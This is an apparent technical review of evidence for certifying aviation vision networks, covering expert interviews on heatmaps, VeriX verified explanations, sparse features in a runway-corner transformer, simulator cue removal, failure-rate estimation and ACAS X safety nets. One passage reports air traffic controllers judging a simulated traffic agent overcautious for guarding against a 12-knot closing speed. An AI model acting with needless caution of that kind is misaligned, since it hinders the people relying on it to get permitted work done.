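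The experts endorsed explanation methods for debugging. They had used them to find errors and biases, to check during development that a model was behaving plausibly, and to understand the data better. They also thought explanations could help AI developers and specialists in the application talk to each other. They doubted that the methods could assure safety or make a model clear to lay users. Many used SHAP because it was free and easy to run, though they were sceptical of its reliability.

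Experts disagreed about how much explanations would matter for certification. Some expected them to matter little, because regulators can set performance thresholds instead or because no explanation of a complex system will be robust and complete enough. Others, often people who had used the methods successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so anything that finds defects early should be part of it. Even they tended to see explanations as a small part of the evidence, alongside testing and formal verification. Almost everyone thought that explainability could not really be measured, or at least not without user studies.

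Two of the experts raised the problem that certifiers assume a manufacturer's evidence is correct and check only whether it meets the standard. This applies directly to heatmaps, which can be wrong even when the manufacturer is honest. Either the manufacturer must guarantee that the heatmap is correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or the certifier must examine how it was made, which takes expertise that many certifiers lack. Tool qualification would solve only part of this problem.

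Fresz and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and framed the certification questions around the EU's AI Act rather than aviation rules. They believe that more interviews would have added little because participants agreed on the main points. That may be right, but people in the same research circles could agree for other reasons.

### The missing study of certifiers

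No published study appears to have given heatmaps to aviation certifiers or flight-test engineers and measured what they decided. At least 62 per cent of the studies in Müller's review used laypeople. Only eight used images from a specialist field: six medical, one sonar and one chess. Fresz and colleagues interviewed certification experts but did not test how they read heatmaps.

The closest aviation work, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), used a different kind of explanation from a heatmap. Air traffic controllers thought aloud while watching two software agents manage simulated traffic, with a display of the aircraft that each agent considered relevant. In one case, an agent was guarding against a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one. A controller pointed out that the difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and judged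 the agent overcautious. The controllers could do this because the display named particular aircraft and they knew which ones mattered. A certifier looking at a heatmap with a red patch on a runway would have much less to disagree with.

A good study would ask certifiers and flight-test engineers to approve or reject landing networks without telling them which ones had planted shortcuts. One group would see real heatmaps, a second would see none, and a third would see maps drawn by an edge detector, to test whether any plausible picture has the same effect.

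Besides measuring each group's detection and false-alarm rates, the researchers should ask reviewers to name the cue they suspect and predict how the network will behave, such as whether its estimate of a runway corner will move by more than two pixels when the hillside is removed from the image. The answers would reveal correct rejections made for the wrong reason. Comparing reviewers' confidence with their accuracy would show whether heatmaps make them more confident without making them more accurate. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), on software that assesses skin lesions, is a useful model because its researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and gave participants an incentive.

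Certifiers are scarce, but the study would need a manageable number of them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase from 50 to 70 per cent in the rejection rate for flawed networks, the researchers would need about 93 independent judgements of such networks in each group. Twenty reviewers per group, each judging five flawed networks, would supply 100, but judgements by the same person are not fully independent, so the study would need somewhat more. The group without heatmaps should get the same number of hours, with tables of errors and the means to edit images and rerun the network, because reviewers could do this work in the time they would otherwise spend on heatmaps.

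## Other evidence about what a network has learned

Without heatmaps, a certifier would still need to know what a landing network had learned. Some other methods do more than attribution to meet EASA's three goals for explanations: strengthening the link between input and output, detecting residual bias and showing the absence of unintended behaviours. Others measure or limit the network's errors directly, without explaining its outputs.

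### Pixels that are enough to hold the output

The impossibility theorems show that attribution scores can fail to predict how the output responds when the image changes. The VeriX system (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022, *VERIX*) finds a set of pixels and proves that holding them fixed keeps the output nearly the same, however the remaining pixels change within a stated limit.

Engineers first choose *ε*, the most that any pixel may change, and *δ*, the largest change in output they will accept. For an original image *x*, a set of pixels *A* is an explanation if every altered image *x*′ that matches *x* on *A*, and differs from it by at most *ε* at every other pixel, satisfies

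|*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *δ*

VeriX builds this set with a verifier, a program that either proves a statement about a network or finds a counterexample. It takes the pixels one at a time and checks whether the output stays within *δ* when the current pixel and all those already found irrelevant vary together. If the verifier proves this, VeriX adds the pixel to the irrelevant group; otherwise, it adds the pixel to the explanation and keeps it fixed in later checks.

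Suppose the two-cue network relies on a threshold marking and a hillside, so *f* = min(1, *m* + *h*), and ignores some grass that is also in its input. Both cues are fully visible, *ε* lets every input vary over its whole range, and *δ* is 0.1.

| Input checked | Inputs allowed to vary | Lowest possible output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | Grass | 1 | Irrelevant |
| Marking | Grass, marking | 1 | Irrelevant |
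| Hillside | Grass, marking, hillside | 0 | In the explanation |

The explanation is the hillside alone, but it would have been the marking alone if VeriX had checked the hillside first. Both explanations are correct, because fixing either cue is enough to keep the output from changing. But an engineer who saw only the marking would not learn that the network can also use the hillside, so it would be worth running VeriX with the cues checked in different orders.

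The explanation also depends on *ε*. With *ε* = 0.4, both cues could fade to 0.6 and the output would still be 1, so the explanation would be empty. In a similar example from Wu and colleagues, every pixel in an image of a handwritten digit became irrelevant at an *ε* of 1 per cent.

VeriX normally checks the least influential pixels first, which tends to produce smaller explanations. It ranks pixels by deleting or inverting each one and recording the change in output, which is a simple form of attribution. A poor ranking makes the explanation larger but cannot make it wrong. On handwritten digits, explanations averaged 181 pixels with this ranking and 294 with a random one. Verifier timeouts also make the explanation larger but not wrong, because VeriX includes any pixel left undecided.

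### From taxiing images to larger networks

Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to a network that estimates an aircraft's sideways distance from the taxiway centreline. Its input images are taken by a camera on the right wing, then cropped and shrunk to 27 by 54 greyscale pixels. The network has two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 units, and its average error on test images was about 0.8 metres.

With *ε* at 5 per cent, the explanations for six sample images mostly followed the centreline and a more distant line. Some also included an unpainted area at the bottom middle of the image. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network has to check whether the centreline is there. That is a reasonable guess, but VeriX proves only that the pixels matter, not why.

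They also suggest that modest changes in brightness, such as those caused by weather, would not compromise taxiing, but the guarantee holds only if the explanation's pixels do not change at all. A passing cloud would darken the whole image, including the centreline. An *ε* of 5 per cent is also only about 13 of the 256 brightness levels, far less than the change caused by worn paint or a missing hillside.

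Run time depends heavily on the type of network. At an *ε* of 3 per cent, one taxiing image took 115 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of 10 units, and 387 seconds for one with two layers of 30. A small convolutional network took almost two and a half hours. At these speeds, 300 images would take under 10 hours for the smallest network and about a month for the convolutional one.

Later work has cut these times. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that checks pixels in batches and splits a batch only when the proof fails. Together with a better ranking, batching reduced the time for a convolutional digit classifier from 439 seconds to 42. Wu, Li and colleagues also found that explanations were larger when the classifier was wrong, averaging 399 pixels against 177 for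 correct answers on one digit network. Engineers could use explanation size to pick out doubtful images after a test flight, but the method takes nearly half a minute for a tiny digit, which is far too slow for use during an approach.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) uses the largest network in this line of work. It has about 17 million parameters, compared with 2.25 million in Daedalean's landing network, and explaining a small colour photograph took an average of 109 minutes. On handwritten digits, explanations covered 457 of the 784 pixels, and the verifier could not decide whether 249 of these were needed. These are averages over three images, and the network had been specially trained to be easy to verify. An applicant would probably have to train a landing network in the same way, which might make it less accurate.

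Other researchers replace the network with a simpler approximation to make proofs easier. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a much smaller network and enlarges it until the explanation is minimal for the original network. *FAME* (2026) reports the first approximate explanations of its kind for a ResNet, a standard image classifier, on small photographs. None of this later work used runway images.

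### Features inside a landing network

VeriX and attribution both deal with pixels, so neither is well suited to finding a shortcut that affects the whole image, such as haze or colour grading. Valentin and colleagues look for such shortcuts inside the network. They argue that a landing network should at least represent content, such as runway edges, separately from style, such as lighting, and should rely mostly on content.

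They tested this on a vision transformer that locates the four corners of a runway. The network cuts a 224-pixel crop into 256 patches and describes each with a list of 384 numbers, *z*. For each corner, the last stage gives every patch a score *w*·*z*, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the patch positions. This stage has only about 1,500 parameters, too few to do much processing, so whatever the network has learned about runways must be in the patch descriptions.

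Almost two thirds of the images come from airports with parallel runways, so Valentin and colleagues painted a small coloured square in the corner of those crops to show which runway they meant. The median error on the test images was 1.9 pixels. The mean was 4.4 pixels because the network did much worse on some difficult images, such as those where the runway was partly hidden.

To find out what the descriptions contain, they used an algorithm called K-SVD to build a dictionary of 512 features. Each feature *dⱼ* is a fixed list of 384 numbers, and the algorithm approximates each patch as

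*z* ≈ *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + … + *x*₅₁₂*d*₅₁₂

with no more than eight of the *x* values different from zero. This captured over 90 per cent of the variation in a held-back sample of patches.

They then sorted the features by how evenly each occurs across four of LARD 2.0's image sources (the three providers of satellite imagery and one flight simulator). They measured this by dividing the standard deviation of a feature's frequency across the sources by its mean frequency. A feature active in 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 per cent of patches scores 0.035, while one active in 8 per cent of patches from one source and none from the others scores 1.73. They classed the half of the features with the lowest scores as content and the other half as style.

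The features they displayed fit these labels. Content features responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, and style features responded to textures and rendering artefacts. But they showed only four of each and described the selection as slightly curated, so it is weak evidence about the other 504 features.

Finally, they estimated how much the corner estimates rely on each feature:

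reliance on feature *j* = ‖*Wdⱼ*‖ × average of |*xⱼ*|

where *W* holds the last stage's weights for the four corners. Across five training runs, content features accounted for 82 per cent of the total on average. The paper's abstract calls this "almost all", which is generous when 18 per cent falls on style.

### What the 82 per cent leaves open

Valentin and colleagues trained a second version of the network without the general image training that the first had received. Its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. Content accounted for 80 per cent of its total, and the difference from the first network's share was well within the variation between training runs. They acknowledge that the content share cannot explain the gap in accuracy, so a regulator could not use that share to tell which network is better.

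The share a poor network would get is also unclear. It may not be 50 per cent, even though half the features are content by definition. A feature that is active on nearly every patch cannot vary much between sources, so it counts as content, and its frequent activity also raises its reliance score. Repeating the calculation with random weights in the last stage would show how much of the 82 per cent comes from this effect.

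A feature can also get a high reliance score without affecting the estimated corners. This would happen if haze added the same amount to every patch's score, because the weights would not change. Switching features off one at a time and measuring how far the corners move would show which features affect the estimate. Valentin and colleagues leave such tests for future work.

The definition of content causes a more basic difficulty. The paper points out that if all four sources share an artefact, such as clear skies, the method will count it as content. A hillside beside an airport also appears in every source that shows the airport, so a feature that responds to hills could easily pass as content. Approach lights, on the other hand, might be bright in a simulator and invisible in satellite pictures, which would make a legitimate cue look like style. The method can therefore detect reliance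 on the look of a particular source, a bias that heatmaps are likely to miss, but not reliance on the wrong object.

The network has to use the coloured square to choose between parallel runways, so the square could have provided a partial check on whether the method can identify a cue the network uses. Valentin and colleagues excluded that patch so that no feature would represent the square.

### A monitor for missing features

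Valentin and colleagues also use the features to decide, during flight, whether to trust an estimate. Their monitor averages the patch descriptions, giving most weight to the patches that determined the corners, and lists the features present in the result. It then calculates

probability that the image is usable = *σ*(*b* + Σ *βⱼaⱼ*)

where *aⱼ* is 1 if feature *j* is present and 0 otherwise, and *σ* converts the total into a probability. The constant *b* cannot be positive and the weights *βⱼ* cannot be negative, so the monitor rejects an image by default and each feature it finds can only count in the image's favour. In the version they highlight, training left 34 of the 512 features with non-zero weights, and 78 per cent of those were content features.

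The test of the monitor compared ordinary crops with crops of the same images that had all four runway corners outside the frame. The AUROC was 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen ordinary crop got a higher probability than a randomly chosen crop without corners 96 per cent of the time. A safety monitor with this AUROC could still miss many crops without corners. If the two groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejected 1 per cent of ordinary crops would catch only about 56 per cent of those without corners, and one that rejected 5 per cent would catch about 80 per cent.

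The task is also easy, because a crop with no runway corners means that the earlier stage, which finds the runway, has failed badly. It would be harder to detect a network that judges distance from a hillside when the runway is visible, or one that misplaces the far threshold by three pixels. The monitor might well accept both cases, because the usual runway features would be present. Valentin and colleagues present the monitor as a check on how the network represents the scene, in addition to EASA's monitoring of inputs and outputs. The experiment supports that claim only for scenes with no runway corners.

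### Removing a cue in a simulator

If engineers suspect that a network relies on a particular cue, they can test this without analysing the network. A simulator can render the same approach with and without the hillside, keeping the position and light the same. The difference between the network's two estimates is the hillside's effect on its estimate for that approach. Editing a photograph gives the same kind of evidence, as it did for the horse classifier, but a simulator can fill the gap with plausible terrain instead of a grey patch.

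Engineers should remove cues in combination as well as one at a time, because when two cues are redundant, the network can use either one if the other is missing. Three suspected cues can be present or removed in eight combinations, so testing 300 approaches would require 2,400 images. A network that processes 30 images a second would take 80 seconds to process them, although rendering them would take longer.

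Swapping or altering a cue can be more informative than removing it. If the network estimates distance partly from the apparent size of a hill, doubling the hill's height should make the network place the aircraft too close to the runway. An error in the predicted direction is hard to explain as a reaction to an unfamiliar picture. As a control, engineers could enlarge a wood or a warehouse that should not affect the network's distance estimate.

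The same method works for style. Engineers could give a Google Earth image the colours of Bing Maps without moving anything in it, then measure how far the estimated corners shift. Rendering the landing approach again from Bing Maps would be a less reliable test, because any remaining offset between the two sources would also move the corners.

The average shift can hide an effect, because hills on the left and right might pull the estimate in opposite directions and cancel out. Counting the approaches in which a corner moves by more than two pixels is better. As with clean heatmaps, 300 independent approaches without such a shift would put an upper limit of about 1 per cent on its rate. Here, though, the limit does not depend on an unknown detection rate, because the test measures the effect directly.

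The result covers only the cues that engineers thought to remove, and only as the simulator renders them. Durand and colleagues recommend validating any simulator with flight tests, which here could mean editing the same hillside out of some real approach images and comparing the shifts. No published study appears to have run a full test of this kind on a landing network. The closest is the simulator work by Durand and colleagues, which varies flight conditions rather than a suspected cue.

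### Evidence that needs no account of the reasons

Durand and colleagues estimate how often a runway detector fails. Their algorithm fits a simple model to the failures found so far and uses it to choose which simulated conditions to try next, rather than drawing approaches at random. It then weights the results by how often each condition is expected to occur in service. In a worked example that varied distance and glide slope, the estimated failure rate was 5.8 × 10⁻³ per approach, or 58 times the target of 10⁻⁴. They had stopped the search early to illustrate what an applicant could do next, such as using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway.

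An estimated failure rate covers only the conditions the engineers chose to vary. Durand and colleagues also recommend training on every runway the aircraft will use, which they call healthy overfitting. A detector trained this way can rely on a familiar hillside to recognize a runway, which is safe only while the hillside remains. A failure rate measured before the hillside was quarried would not include that risk, but a test with the hillside removed would reveal it.

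Uncertainty estimates help during flight. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to give a standard deviation with each corner coordinate. On validation images, the stated uncertainties were close to the real errors but slightly too small, so the researchers suggest increasing them by about 20 per cent.

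They added a check borrowed from satellite navigation. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four estimated corners, calculates where the corners would appear from that position and orientation, and raises an alarm if the mismatch is too large for the stated uncertainties. The four corners provide eight coordinates, and determining position and orientation takes six, which leaves two for detecting an inconsistency. In an artificial test that misplaced the far end of the runway by 184 metres, the faulty cases were clearly separate from the normal ones.

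The check fails when the corner errors are consistent with each other. If a network judged distance from a hillside and drew the whole runway outline slightly too large, the corners would still fit a possible position, only closer to the runway, and the check would not raise an alarm. It can therefore catch a single misplaced corner well but is poor at detecting the kind of shortcut that explanations are meant to find.

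A safety net gives the strongest guarantee, but only for systems with a few inputs and a known correct answer for each combination of inputs. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built safety nets for simplified versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. They ran small networks on every point in the original lookup tables and stored each point where a network gave the wrong advisory. In use, the system checks the stored points first and runs the network only if the current point is not among them.

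The networks were right on an average of 99.65 per cent of points for horizontal advisories and 97.77 per cent for vertical ones. Including the stored corrections, the two systems take up about 5 and 223 megabytes, while the original table needs at least 4 gigabytes. The full ACAS X covers far more situations, so a production version would be much larger. The corrections guarantee that every answer on the grid is correct, whatever the networks have learned. Between grid points the system uses the nearest one, and Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for the continuous range to future work. The method can't extend to camera images, because nobody could list every possible image with its correct answer.

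### How the methods compare

The last column of the table shows which of EASA's three goals for explanations each method serves best. If a method serves none of them, the column shows the certification need it does serve.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Largest network shown | Goal served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | None about how the output responds to a realistic change | From 0.2 seconds an image (Grad-CAM) to about 3 minutes (D-RISE) | Full-size object detectors | Input-output link, and leads to possible bias |
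| VeriX and its successors | Output stays within *δ* if the chosen pixels are fixed and the rest change by at most *ε* | 2 minutes to 2.4 hours per taxiing image | 30 hidden units for the published taxiing explanations, 17 million parameters for small photographs | Input-output link, one image at a time |
| Sparse features | None | One dictionary per network, then little per image | Vision transformer for runway corners | Residual bias towards an image source's style |
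| Monitor based on sparse features | None, AUROC of 0.96 on artificial crops | One small calculation per image | The same transformer | Monitoring in flight |
| Removing cues in a simulator | Statistical limit on how often a named cue shifts the output | Two or more rendered images per approach | No full test on a landing network | Residual bias, for suspected cues |
| Statistical verification | Estimated failure rate over the conditions varied | Many simulated approaches | Runway detector based on ResNet-50 | Probability targets |
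| Uncertainty with a geometric check | Known false-alarm rate, if errors match the stated uncertainties | Runs at 30 to 60 images a second | ResNet-18 for the geometric check | Monitoring in flight |
| Safety net | Correct at every grid point | 77 and 269 hours of training for the two systems | Five hidden layers of 100 units | Absence of unintended behaviours, on the grid |
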